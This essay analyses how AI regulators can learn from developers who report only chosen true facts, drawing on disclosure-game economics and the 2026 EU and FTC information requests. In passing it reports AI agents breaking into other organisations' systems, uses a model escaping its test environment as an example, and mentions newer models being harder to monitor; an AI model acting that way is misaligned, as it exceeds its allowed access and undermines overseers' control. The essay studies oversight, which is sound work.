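# How much regulators can learn when AI developers choose which true facts to report

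## What do regulators ask AI developers, and what can a true answer leave out?

AI regulators depend on the companies that develop AI models for most of their technical facts. A developer knows what its model can do, which tests its staff ran and what went wrong in them. A regulator mostly has to ask for this information, and may do so through an information request, which is a formal demand for answers or documents. A developer can respond with only true statements and still leave the regulator with a wrong picture, because the developer chooses which facts to report, how to measure them and what to compare them with.

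### The requests of 2026

The European Union's AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. Mätzler, whose company represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were not all that simple. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most powerful ones, got extra questions about their duty to assess and reduce the dangers of those models.

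The European Commission sent letters to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. It did not name the companies, but it asked them how they comply with European copyright rules. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technology, described those questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outside, and how they monitor use of a model after release. The requests were a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation, according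 to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a 9 October report by the German news agency dpa. A story that Euronext carried cites officials as saying that both companies had briefed the Commission before going public. Both had also voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged those documents insufficient, according to press reports that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

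The Commission asked the two firms fairly specific questions. According to a Commission spokesperson cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that by 6 December the Commission was "currently assessing" the replies and could open formal proceedings that month or in January.

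On 14 October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, of more than 50 pages each. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the agency wants marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency also plans to make senior executives testify.

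A company has less chance to shape its documents for a regulator than its answers. It writes the answers after reading the questions, with its lawyers' help, while employees mostly wrote the documents earlier and for other readers. FTC staff can also use marketing materials to compare what a company told its customers with what its engineers recorded.

The EU can ask for documents too, but it relies heavily on companies' written submissions. The law firm Orrick (2024) pointed out that in most cases the AI Act gives the Commission no direct power to interview people, take statements or inspect premises. The Commission can, however, test the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to source code, the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour) and anything else the developer's own employees can access. The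 Commission is therefore better placed to check a claim about how a model behaves today than one about what the company's staff knew at an earlier date.

Regulators also get information without requesting it. Developers file standing reports because a rule or code calls for them, such as the safety frameworks, model reports and serious-incident reports on the European Commission's list for general-purpose models. In a voluntary pre-release review, a developer lets a government body examine a model before launch, on terms both sides agree. Any voluntary access depends on the company's willingness. In May 2026, the broadcaster KFGO reported a Commission spokesperson's remarks that OpenAI was "proactively offering" the Commission access to a model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, quoted the same spokesperson as saying that once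 the AI Office had its enforcement powers, the Commission would make sure it got access to Anthropic's Mythos model if needed.

### What a regulator can check

Many of the facts at issue come from evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or how it behaves. For example, engineers might have a model attack a deliberately vulnerable computer network and count how often it gets in. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's evaluations and safeguards. The developer selects what goes into the card, often from a much larger body of test results.

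Some of this material is verifiable evidence, meaning facts that a developer can withhold but cannot fake, because someone can check them. One example is the log of a test on a saved copy of a model, since an outsider with access to the same copy can rerun the test. A statement like "We take security extremely seriously" is not verifiable evidence, because an outsider could not check it even with full access.

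In an open letter of November 2026, which Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, evaluation results and the computing power that a developer used. If they are right, the regulator currently takes on trust a fair amount of evidence that is verifiable in principle.

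### True answers, lies, refusals and ignorance

Selective framing means answering with true statements chosen, measured or arranged to favour whoever is answering. To see how it differs from similar practices, suppose a regulator asks whether a model has ever escaped its test environment, and the developer's records show that it did so twice.

Answering "No, never" would be a lie. Leaving the question blank or pleading confidentiality would be a refusal. If the developer kept no logs that could settle the matter, it would not know the answer. But suppose both escapes involved an early version of the model, and the developer writes, "The version we sell has never left its test environment." That is true and roughly answers the question, but a regulator who reads it quickly will believe that nothing happened. This is a half-truth, a true statement that misleads because of what it omits.

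Lies, refusals and selective framing cause different problems for a regulator. A lie leaves a false statement on file, which a leaked log or a former employee may later expose. A refusal is visible, and in the EU it can lead to a second request and then a fine if the company still does not reply, as Euractiv explains. Misleading answers can also bring fines. Selective framing leaves the regulator with no false statement to find and no missing answer to notice.

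A developer may truthfully say "We have no evidence that the model can do this," but a regulator can't tell from that statement alone why the evidence is missing. The science may be too young to offer a good test, or somebody may have suspected what a test would show and decided not to run it.

A developer can answer selectively without trying to mislead. It may have thousands of test results, and no regulator wants all of them in a letter. Under the EU's 2026 regulation, a company that responds to the Commission's preliminary findings must do so "succinctly" and within set length limits, and what it submits must also be "correct, complete and not misleading". To be both brief and complete, the company has to decide what counts as important.

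People can make that decision in good faith and still be biased. Engineers who believe their model is safe will tend to find fault with the tests it failed, and sometimes they will be right. Leaving out a faulty test improves the answer, but a regulator who sees only the answer can't tell whether the missing test was faulty or just embarrassing. If the test was sound, the regulator loses the same information whatever the motive for leaving it out.

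### Ways to frame a technical answer

A developer has a fairly short list of choices. The examples here are all invented, and in each one every statement to the regulator is true.

| What the developer chooses | Example |
|---|---|
| Which tests | It reports six tests in which the model refused to write malicious code and omits two in which it complied. |
| Which model version | It gives results for the model with its safety filters on, though some business customers use it with the filters off. |
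| Which measure or threshold | It reports how often an attack succeeds on the first try, though a real attacker can try a hundred times. |
| Which comparison | It writes that the model helps hackers no more than a rival's does, when both help far more than last year's models. |
| Averaging | It reports that the model refuses 98% of harmful requests across ten equal categories: 100% in nine of them and 80% in the tenth. |
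| A narrow reading of the question | Asked about "security incidents", it counts only leaks of customer data, which excludes an agent's escape from a test. |
| Vague wording | It writes that outside experts "tested the model extensively", when two experts had three days each. |
| Order and emphasis | It opens with thirty pages on safeguards and puts the safeguard that failed in an appendix. |

A developer who picks the tests or the model version keeps some results out of the answer altogether. An average includes every result, but the reader cannot recover the individual results from it. Order and emphasis hide nothing from a reader who has time to read the whole document, so they are the mildest item on the list for a well-staffed regulator, but perhaps a serious one for an office with 30 replies to read.

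The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic leave room for true but incomplete answers. The number of incidents depends on what the developer counts as an incident, and on whether an agent that breaks out of one test and into three companies has caused one or three. "Where the EU was affected" could refer to the location of a victim's headquarters, its servers or its customers. Asked about changed practices, a company could say "we have strengthened our monitoring" whether it had rebuilt its systems or hired one more analyst. Whether new models are harder to monitor depends on which older model the developer picks for comparison. The questions, as the spokesperson summarised them, would permit such answers, but this is not evidence that either company gave them.

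*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, by Ezell and Bucknall, offers a broader scheme, which sorts the ways tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical companies handled evidence of risk into four types. "Information generation" is influence over what research is done and how. "Information visibility" is control over who sees the results, inside and outside the company. "Perceived information credibility" concerns how people interpret the evidence and how much they trust it. "Information acknowledgment" is avoiding or limiting recognition that a risk exists.

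The two lists partly overlap. Choosing which tests or versions to report affects visibility. A flattering comparison affects how results are interpreted, so it is closest to credibility, and reading a question narrowly can be a way to avoid acknowledging a risk. Ezell and Bucknall's scheme is broader because it also includes outright concealment and distortion, whereas selective framing uses only true statements. The scheme also covers companies shaping the research itself, which determines what facts there are to frame. A regulator could ask a perfect question about test results and learn nothing from the answer if the company never ran the revealing test.

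That is presumably why Ezell and Bucknall include "mandating experimentation" among the seven kinds of policy they discuss. They also discuss moving risk assessment outside the firm, limiting confidentiality protections and protecting people who report risks. The AI Office has started on the last of these with a whistleblower tool, which Mätzler mentions alongside the office's first requests.

### A running example

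A small case makes it possible to put figures on what a regulator loses when a developer selects. All its numbers are invented.

A developer has run ten tests of whether its model helps attackers break into networks. The model passes a test if it gives no useful help. A well-safeguarded model passes each test with probability 0.8, and a poorly safeguarded one with probability 0.4. For either kind of model, the test results are independent. The regulator knows these probabilities but not which kind the model is, and initially considers the two kinds equally likely. The developer has seen all ten results. Each result is verifiable evidence, so the developer can withhold a failure but cannot report it as a pass.

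In real evaluations, tests that share a flaw tend to go wrong together, many results are scores rather than passes and failures, and no regulator knows the true pass rates in advance. The simple version omits these complications but keeps the cause of the difficulty. Good models fail some tests and bad models pass some, so a developer with either kind will almost always have a few passes to show.

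## Can a sceptical regulator force a full answer?

According to a well-known argument in economics, a regulator need not worry much about what a developer leaves out. If the regulator assumes that anything missing is bad news, the developer does best to show everything. The argument comes from the theory of disclosure games, in which an informed party chooses what verifiable evidence to show a decision-maker. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, wrote mainly about sellers and buyers, but Milgrom also gives a regulated firm and its regulator as an example.

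### The unravelling argument

Suppose a developer's model has a safety score from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest and all five scores are equally likely. The developer knows the score and can either prove it to the regulator or stay silent. The regulator treats the model according to the score it expects, so the developer wants the regulator to expect as high a score as possible.

If every developer stayed silent, the regulator would expect the average score, 3. A developer with a 4 or a 5 would then do better to show it. The regulator can work this out, so it concludes that a silent developer has a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. Now a developer with a 3 gains by showing it. That leaves developers with a 1 or a 2, which average 1.5, so those with a 2 show their scores too. Only developers with a 1 stay silent, and the regulator knows that silence means a 1.

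Economists call this unravelling. Developers disclose all their evidence because the regulator assumes the worst about anything they could have shown but did not, a practice called sceptical inference. The developer with a 2 reveals its poor score, even if it isn't especially honest, because hiding it would make the regulator assume something worse.

Vague statements don't help the developer either. Grossman imagines a seller of boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says a box has "at least six", a buyer should conclude that it has exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. A seller who says nothing presumably has an empty box.

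The general proof starts with any group of developers who have different scores but give the regulator the same answer. The regulator can respond only to the group's average score. The highest-scoring developer is above that average, so it gains by proving its own score, and no such group can last. Milgrom proves the same result differently. Every developer can prove its true score, so none will accept an estimate below it. A regulator that reasons correctly does not overestimate scores on average, so if no developer's score is underestimated, none can be overestimated either.

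### What the argument assumes

The argument needs four things to be true:

- The regulator knows that the evidence exists.
- The developer can show it at no cost.
- Someone can check it.
- Everyone knows which way the developer wants the decision to go.

Milgrom notes that in his version the buyer can force a full answer only if they can verify each piece of evidence and also the statement "I have reported everything I know".

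That is a lot to ask when a developer has run thousands of tests. The regulator may be able to check every result it sees without knowing how many others there are, so the developer can pick its best results from a large pool. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Shaofei Jiang, 2019) gives the example of a hedge fund that trades privately for a while before it opens to investors, and then shows them part of its record. The investors don't know when the trading began, so however long a record the manager shows them, it may omit earlier losses.

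The developer's wishes may also be unclear, because it has more than one audience. A high score on a hacking test could impress investors and alarm a regulator. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which a firm wants to look valuable to investors, but looking very valuable makes an outsider more likely to harm it. In some of the model's equilibria (patterns of behaviour in which nobody gains by acting differently), the firm discloses only middling values. A regulator facing such a developer could not tell whether silence meant a very low result or a very high one.

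### When the developer may not have the evidence

A regulator often asks for the results of a test that the developer may never have run. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, and Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, studied this problem for company managers. Managers who have no information cannot prove that they have none, so managers with bad news can pretend to be uninformed.

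Suppose the safety score is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and let p be the probability that the developer has run the test. A developer with a score reports it if it is above some cut-off t and hides it otherwise, while one without a score has to stay silent.

The cut-off depends on what the regulator should expect from a silent developer. There are two ways to end up silent:

- With probability 1 − p, the developer has no score. Its model's expected score is then 1/2.
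- With probability p·t, the developer has a score below t and hides it. The expected score is then t/2.

The regulator's estimate is the average of these, weighted by their probabilities:

[(1 − p)·(1/2) + p·t·(t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p·t]

A developer whose score is exactly t must do equally well by showing it or hiding it, so this estimate has to equal t. Setting the two equal and multiplying out gives

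p·t² + 2(1 − p)·t − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Chance that the developer has a score | Cut-off below which it hides the score | Share of all developers who stay silent | Share of silent developers who are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

If a regulator is slightly unsure whether a developer has a score, surprisingly many developers can hide theirs. Even when 99% of developers have a score, about one in eleven of those withholds it.

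In the lecture slides *Module 4*, Xu Jiang (2025) explains this as the "benefit of doubt" that investors have to give a silent firm. Investors are sceptical, but not extremely so. When 90% of developers have a score, the regulator should treat a silent developer as if its score were 0.24. This is hard on a developer that never ran the test, since its model's expected score is 0.5, but generous to one that is hiding a 0.05.

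The cut-off is also higher when investors expect better news from a firm. A developer with a good reputation can therefore hide a result that a less trusted one would have to show. Smith notes, however, that if scores follow a bell curve and the whole curve moves up, the cut-off moves up with it, so the share of developers hiding their scores stays the same.

Outside news can push a developer to disclose information it had withheld. Jung and Kwon consider a case in which investors learn bad news independently and managers then disclose that things are not as bad as feared. The timing suggests that the managers had the information all along. Similarly, if a developer publishes an old test result a week after an outside researcher finds a flaw in its model, a regulator might infer that the developer had been withholding the result.

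### When showing the evidence is costly

Even when a developer clearly has the evidence, it may have a good reason not to show it. Test logs can reveal trade secrets about how the developer trained the model. A complete record of a successful attack on a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to repeat it.

Smith suggests, as a rule of thumb, that if a firm obviously has the information, the cost of disclosing it is the likelier reason for its silence. If outsiders can't tell whether the firm has the information, their doubt may explain the silence instead. So a developer that mentions a test in its system card but withholds the results can't claim not to have them, and can only cite the cost of disclosure.

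The standard model of costs is Verrecchia's, from 1983. In a simple version that Smith sets out, showing the evidence costs every firm the same amount, c. A developer then shows its score only if the score, minus the cost, is better than what the regulator assumes about silent developers. The cut-off T satisfies

T − c = the average score of developers below T

If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and developers hide those below a threshold T, the average hidden score is T/2, so T = 2c, where c is the cost of reporting. If that cost is worth 0.1 on the score scale, developers hide every score below 0.2, and the regulator correctly treats silence as a score of 0.1. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no developer reports a score.

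In practice the cost of disclosure will differ between developers, and outsiders won't know it. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, build a model in which each firm's cost is random and only the firm knows it. Verrecchia's model is the special case where every firm has the same cost. Dye's is the special case where the cost is either zero or infinite, with an infinite cost representing a firm that has no evidence to disclose. Between these extremes silence is harder to interpret, since some silent developers have good scores but high disclosure costs.

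Bertomeu and colleagues also prove that full disclosure can still be an equilibrium when disclosure is costly, as long as a firm's cost never exceeds the value of what it has to show. This corrects the common belief that any cost leads to some hiding. Suppose the cost is always a fifth of the developer's score. If the silent developers have scores from 0 up to t, their average is t/2, but the best of them could show its score and keep 0.8t. It discloses, the next best follows, and unravelling continues to the end.

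In AI security, though, disclosing bad results probably does more harm than disclosing good ones. The worse a model does on a test of its safeguards, the more useful the details tend to be to an attacker. Developers with the worst results would therefore have the strongest excuse for withholding them.

Even where full disclosure is an equilibrium, firms may not reach it. If there is also an equilibrium with some hiding, Bertomeu and colleagues expect firms to settle on the one with the least disclosure. They reason that firms could propose a more favourable interpretation of silence. Exactly the firms that benefit from that interpretation would then stay silent, which would make it correct.

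They also fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts and found that disclosure costs were high on average and varied a lot. This variation helps explain why managers volunteer so much bad news, which the simpler models rule out. These disclosures are somewhat reassuring for a regulator, but companies forecasting their earnings are very different from AI developers reporting failed safety tests.

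A regulator can lower the cost of disclosure by reading sensitive logs at the developer's offices instead of taking copies, which reduces the risk of a leak. It can also penalise silence, which affects the developer's choice in the same way as lowering that cost. In the example above, where showing the evidence costs 0.1, a fine equivalent to 0.05 would lower the cut-off from 0.2 to 0.1, and a fine equivalent to 0.1 would lead the developer to disclose everything. But some secrecy protects the public as well as the company, and a regulator that forced a developer to hand over working attack instructions and then lost them would do real damage.

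### Vague answers and blunt decisions

In the simplest version of the argument, the regulator rewards every small improvement in its estimate of the score. But many real decisions are less fine-grained, and a regulator may only choose between clearing a model and blocking it.

Suppose the regulator in the earlier example, where scores run from 1 to 5, clears a model if it expects a score of at least 4. Developers with a 3, 4 or 5 all truthfully write, "Our score is at least 3." The average of those three scores is 4, so the regulator clears them all. Developers with a 4 or 5 have no reason to say more, because they are already cleared. Developers with a 3 are cleared too, though the regulator would have blocked them if it had known their exact score.

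The regulator could instead read "at least 3" as a 3, as Grossman's apple buyer would. If developers expected that, those with a 4 or 5 would prove their exact scores, only those with a 3 would still write "at least 3", and the sceptical reading would be correct. Both patterns are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on how developers expect the regulator to read their reports. A regulator can therefore benefit from announcing its reading in advance.

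Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) work out how far this can go in *Withholding Verifiable Information*. In their example, a seller knows the quality of a product, which lies between 0 and 1. The buyer buys the product with an add-on if she expects a quality of at least 0.75, the product alone if she expects at least 0.5 but less than 0.75, and otherwise nothing. The seller earns 1 if she buys both and, in one version of the example, 0.5 if she buys the product alone.

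In the seller's best equilibrium, products with a quality above about 0.69 share a message with products between 0.25 and about 0.31. The average quality of this group is exactly 0.75, so the buyer takes the add-on. Products between about 0.31 and 0.69 sell without it. Some fairly bad products therefore do better than mediocre ones, even though the seller never lies and the buyer reasons perfectly. The same game also has an equilibrium with full disclosure, and equilibria at every level of profit between these two.

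An AI developer would need a message that covers both very good and rather bad models. A loosely defined label such as "meets our internal safety standard" might work, if the standard had an exception for the right kind of bad model. The danger is therefore greatest when the developer defines the categories.

A regulator can also weaken disclosure by tailoring its demands too closely to what each developer reveals. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) consider a buyer who can prove to a monopolist how much she values a product. If she proves that it is worth exactly $100 to her, the seller charges $100 and she gains nothing from the purchase. Buyers therefore have no incentive to prove their exact values, so unravelling need not start. An AI regulator could create a similar situation by asking each developer how much it could spend on safeguards before withdrawing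 its model, and then requiring exactly that much.

In such settings, theory offers very little basis for predicting how much the informed party will reveal. Ali and colleagues compare disclosure with a case in which the informed party can commit in advance to a rule about what to reveal. They prove that for every outcome such a rule could produce, the disclosure game has an equilibrium arbitrarily close to it. These outcomes range from full disclosure to none.

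Among other conditions, the proof requires that the informed party never gains by revealing everything, and that every possible statement has a worst type that nobody who could make the statement would want to pass for. The paper finds that these conditions hold in insurance, where customers can disclose medical information. Depending on the equilibrium, the option to disclose can leave customers better or worse off than having no way to disclose.

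### When the developer chooses what to find out

In all these models, the developer either has the evidence at the start or never gets it. Real developers choose which tests to run, and a regulator usually can't observe that choice. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies someone who secretly chooses what to investigate and then what to show.

His main example carries over to AI quite easily. Suppose the developer and the regulator both initially think a model has a 25% chance of being safe. The regulator gives limited approval if it thinks the chance is at least 40%, and full approval if it thinks the chance is at least 80%. Limited approval is worth 1 to the developer and full approval is worth 3. The developer can run any test it likes for free, but it can prove to the regulator only that its findings put the chance of safety at 50% or more.

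If the regulator could watch the testing, the developer would choose a fairly strict test that every safe model passes and only 1 in 12 unsafe models passes. A pass would raise the chance that the model is safe to 80% and win full approval. If the testing is secret, the developer would be tempted to switch to an easier test and present the same proof. The regulator expects this, so it assumes the chance of safety is exactly 50%, the lowest the proof allows. The developer then has no reason to aim for more than 50%, so it picks a test that a third of unsafe models pass.

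In this case, sceptical inference lets the regulator learn everything the developer found out. But the regulator still learns rather little about the model, because the developer chose a weak test.

The regulator would learn more if the developer could also prove a 90% chance of safety. Escudé shows that the developer would then switch to a much stricter test, which in these terms only 1 in 27 unsafe models would pass. The regulator would learn most if the developer could prove only complete certainty, because the developer would then investigate fully and report what it found.

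That last result can't be taken too literally, because no set of tests can make anyone certain that a model is safe. Escudé finds that if the developer can't prove anything better than what the regulator already believes, there is an equilibrium in which the developer investigates nothing and reports nothing. Raising the standard of proof therefore helps only as far as good tests can meet it. He also assumes that the developer can't prove how it investigated. If a regulator could inspect the design of the tests and the logs, the developer would find it much harder to switch to an easier test.

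### Can a regulator act on silence?

The regulator first has to decide what score to assume when a developer stays silent, and assuming the lowest possible score is not always best. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 90% of developers have a score between 0 and 1 to report and the rest have none. One way to judge the regulator's estimates is by their average squared error, where the error is the gap between the estimate and the true score. If the regulator infers nothing from silence and assumes the average score of 0.5, developers hide every score below 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.046. If it assumes 0, every developer with a score reports it, but the regulator badly misjudges those without one, and the figure is 0.033. If it assumes 0.24, the figure is 0.019.

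No other reading does better than 0.24 by this measure, so the regulator gains nothing by threatening to be harsher than the evidence warrants. Shaofei Jiang describes a more general result of this kind by Hart, Kremer and Perry. A regulator could reasonably lean lower than 0.24 if it thought that clearing a dangerous model was worse than blocking a safe one.

When 99% of developers have a score, treating silence as a 0 gives an error of 0.0033, compared with 0.0028 for the best reading, so extreme scepticism adds very little error. Regulators should therefore reduce doubt about whether a developer has a score before they treat silence as a bad result. If developers have to run a particular test and keep the results, they can't plausibly say "we don't have that", and the regulator can treat a missing result as a bad one without being unfair to many companies.

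The regulator also needs to be able to act on its conclusion. In the disclosure games, a low estimate hurts the developer immediately, because a buyer pays less or an investor sells. A regulator that suspects the worst may have to justify its decision in court, where a developer's failure to send a file is weak evidence that its model is dangerous. Acting on suspicion is easier under a licensing system, where a company can't sell a product until it has proved it safe. Where models are already on sale, a fine for not answering is probably more realistic. The regulator wouldn't have to guess what the missing file contains, but it would have to show that the developer had the file or should have had it.

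Sceptical inference also requires the regulator to notice that something is missing. Grossman thought his result applied best when a buyer cares about a few specific facts and can ask for them. He thought laws that require sellers to disclose everything important were more useful when buyers don't know what to ask. But he warned that sellers respond to such laws by disclosing enormous amounts of irrelevant material to protect themselves from lawsuits, which makes the important facts harder to find.

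If a regulator asks for the results of a named test that it knows the developer ran, offers to read them confidentially and still gets no answer, it can reasonably assume the worst. It can't assume the worst when it gets a long reply full of favourable results from tests it had never heard of. The developer may well have left out a bad result, but the regulator doesn't know which one to ask for.

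## How much is lost when a developer picks its best results?

Economists call it concealment when someone shows less evidence than they could, leaving a gap that the reader can see. Selection means filling the available space with the most favourable results from a larger pool, so no gap is visible. A developer with hundreds of test results and room for a few has to leave most of them out even if its model is perfectly safe, so a sceptical regulator often has no gap to notice.

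### Why a developer reports its best results

After proving his full-disclosure result, Milgrom studied a case in which the seller has N pieces of true data but the buyer can take in only K of them. Both sides know N and K. A regulator could be in the buyer's position if its rules cap the length of a reply or its staff have time to check only a few results.

In this case there is an equilibrium in which the seller always reports the K most favourable pieces of data. Suppose a developer has safety scores of 90, 80 and 70, may report one of them, and faces a regulator who expects to see the best. If the developer reports the 90, the regulator concludes that the other two scores are at most 90. If it reports the 80, the regulator sees a lower score and also concludes, wrongly, that the other two are at most 80. Both effects make the model look less safe, so the developer reports the 90. The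 proof requires that results are independent for a model of given quality, and that a better result is always stronger evidence of a better model.

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, point out that other equilibria exist, including one in which the sender shows nothing because the reader would treat any evidence as a bad sign. But they prove that if readers always respond more favorably to better evidence, the outcome must be the same as when senders report their best K results.

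Unravelling fails here because the best developers can't distinguish themselves from weaker ones. If there is room for only three results, a developer that passed all ten of its tests reports the same three passes as one that passed only three.

The regulator can still infer that no unreported result is better than the worst reported one. If the three reported scores are 91, 88 and 85, the rest are 85 or lower. But if each result is only a pass or a fail and the three reported ones are all passes, the rest could be any mix of passes and fails.

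### What selection does to the running example

In the running example, well-safeguarded models pass each of the ten tests with probability 0.8, and poorly safeguarded ones with probability 0.4.

The strength of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it from a well-safeguarded model divided by the probability of seeing it from a poorly safeguarded one. The regulator starts with a 50% belief that the model is well safeguarded, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of L moves that belief to L / (1 + L).

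If the regulator picks one test and the model passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, and the regulator's belief that the model is well safeguarded rises from 50% to 67%. If the developer picks the test after seeing all ten results, a reported pass shows only that the model passed at least one test. The probability of this is 1 − 0.2¹⁰, or almost 1, for a well-safeguarded model and 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 0.994, for a poorly safeguarded one. The likelihood ratio is 1.006, so the regulator has learned almost nothing.

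| What the regulator sees | Probability with good safeguards | Probability with poor safeguards | Likelihood ratio | Belief in good safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass on a test the regulator chose | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 67% |
| One pass that the developer chose from ten results | 0.9999999 | 0.994 | 1.006 | 50.2% |
| Three passes on tests the regulator chose | 0.512 | 0.064 | 8 | 89% |
| The best three of ten results, all passes | 0.9999 | 0.833 | 1.20 | 55% |
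| The best six of ten results, all passes | 0.967 | 0.166 | 5.8 | 85% |
| All ten results, eight of them passes | 0.302 | 0.01062 | 28.4 | 97% |

A report of three passes looks the same no matter who chose the tests. A regulator that overlooked the fact that the developer chose them would be 89% sure that a model's safeguards were good, when it should be 55% sure. If it cleared every model with three passes, it would clear 83% of poorly safeguarded models, compared with 6% if it had chosen the tests itself.

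The full table, with its two failures, is much more convincing than three perfect results that the developer picked. Asking for six results instead of three also recovers a lot of the lost information, since only one in six poorly safeguarded models has six passes to show.

### Why a larger pool can help before it hurts

A regulator doesn't always learn more when the developer has fewer results to choose from. Farina and colleagues measure how much a reader learns by the correlation between the reader's conclusion and the truth, which is 0 if the reader learns nothing and 1 if the reader's conclusion is always exactly right.

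The next table gives this figure for the running example when the developer shows its best three results. It assumes the regulator knows how many tests the developer ran and reasons perfectly.

| Tests the developer ran | Informativeness of its best three results |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.04 |

With a fourth test, the developer can drop one result. The chance that a poorly safeguarded model has three passes to show rises from 6% to 18%. Three passes are therefore weaker evidence, and a regulator who sees them is 82% confident that the model is well safeguarded, instead of 89%. Farina and colleagues call this the imitation effect.

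But a fourth test also helps a well-safeguarded model, raising its chance of having three passes to show from 51% to 82%. This makes a report that includes a failure look much worse. If the developer ran only three tests, two passes and a failure slightly raise the regulator's belief that the model is well safeguarded, to 57%. If it ran four, the same report means it had no third pass to show, and belief drops to 31%. This is the revelation effect, and with four tests it outweighs the imitation effect.

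As the pool grows further, developers of both kinds nearly always have three passes, so the regulator hardly ever sees a revealing failure. Farina and colleagues prove that for any fixed K, informativeness eventually falls to zero as N grows. The proof requires that the number of possible grades is limited and that even the worst model has some chance of the top grade on each test.

### An experiment with urns

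Farina and colleagues tested the theory on 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. In each round, a computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were labelled A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D, and in the yellow urn these shares were reversed.

One student, the sender, saw the colour of the urn and N balls drawn from it, and could show up to K of the balls to another student, the reader. The reader estimated how likely the urn was to be red. The sender earned more for a higher estimate, whatever the urn's colour, while the reader earned more for an accurate one. Students kept the same role for 30 rounds with randomly changing partners, and the analysis uses the last 15 rounds, after they had some practice.

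Each student played one of six versions, with K set to 1 or 3 and N set to K, 10 or 50. Everyone knew both numbers. When N equalled K, a sender could hide balls but had no larger pool to choose from.

| Balls the sender could show (K) | Balls the sender had (N) | Share of the space that senders filled | Predicted informativeness | Informativeness for a perfect reader | Actual informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
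| 1 | 1 | 66% | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 95% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 97% | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Senders with no spare balls left about a third of their spaces empty. Senders with 10 or 50 balls filled nearly all of theirs, and with better balls. If an A counts as 4 and a D or an empty space counts as 1, the average for senders who could show three balls rose from 2.27 with no spare balls to 3.24 with 10 balls and 3.54 with 50. Balls picked at random would have averaged 2.5. A rule that forced senders to fill every space would therefore have changed very little when the pool was large.

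When senders could show three balls, actual informativeness rose from 0.59 to 0.62 and then fell to 0.15. The rise was not statistically significant, but informativeness was significantly lower with 50 balls than with three.

The contents of the urns explain most of this pattern. A sender with ten balls has at least three As about 90% of the time if the urn is red, but only 7% of the time if it is yellow, so three As are strong evidence that the urn is red. A sender with 50 balls almost always has at least three As if the urn is red, and has them 89% of the time if it is yellow. If every sender showed their best balls, three As from a sender with 50 balls should raise a reader's belief that the urn is red from 50% to only 53%.

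A perfect reader would have learned clearly more from senders with ten balls than from senders with three (0.82 against 0.73). Real readers gained much less from the extra balls. The revelation effect therefore seems to be real in what senders showed, but a regulator probably shouldn't count on benefiting from it.

### Senders who did not want to deceive

Senders with 50 balls revealed far more information than the theory predicts. When K was 1, a perfect reader could have reached 0.38 instead of the predicted 0.06. To find out why, Farina and colleagues grouped the senders by behavior.

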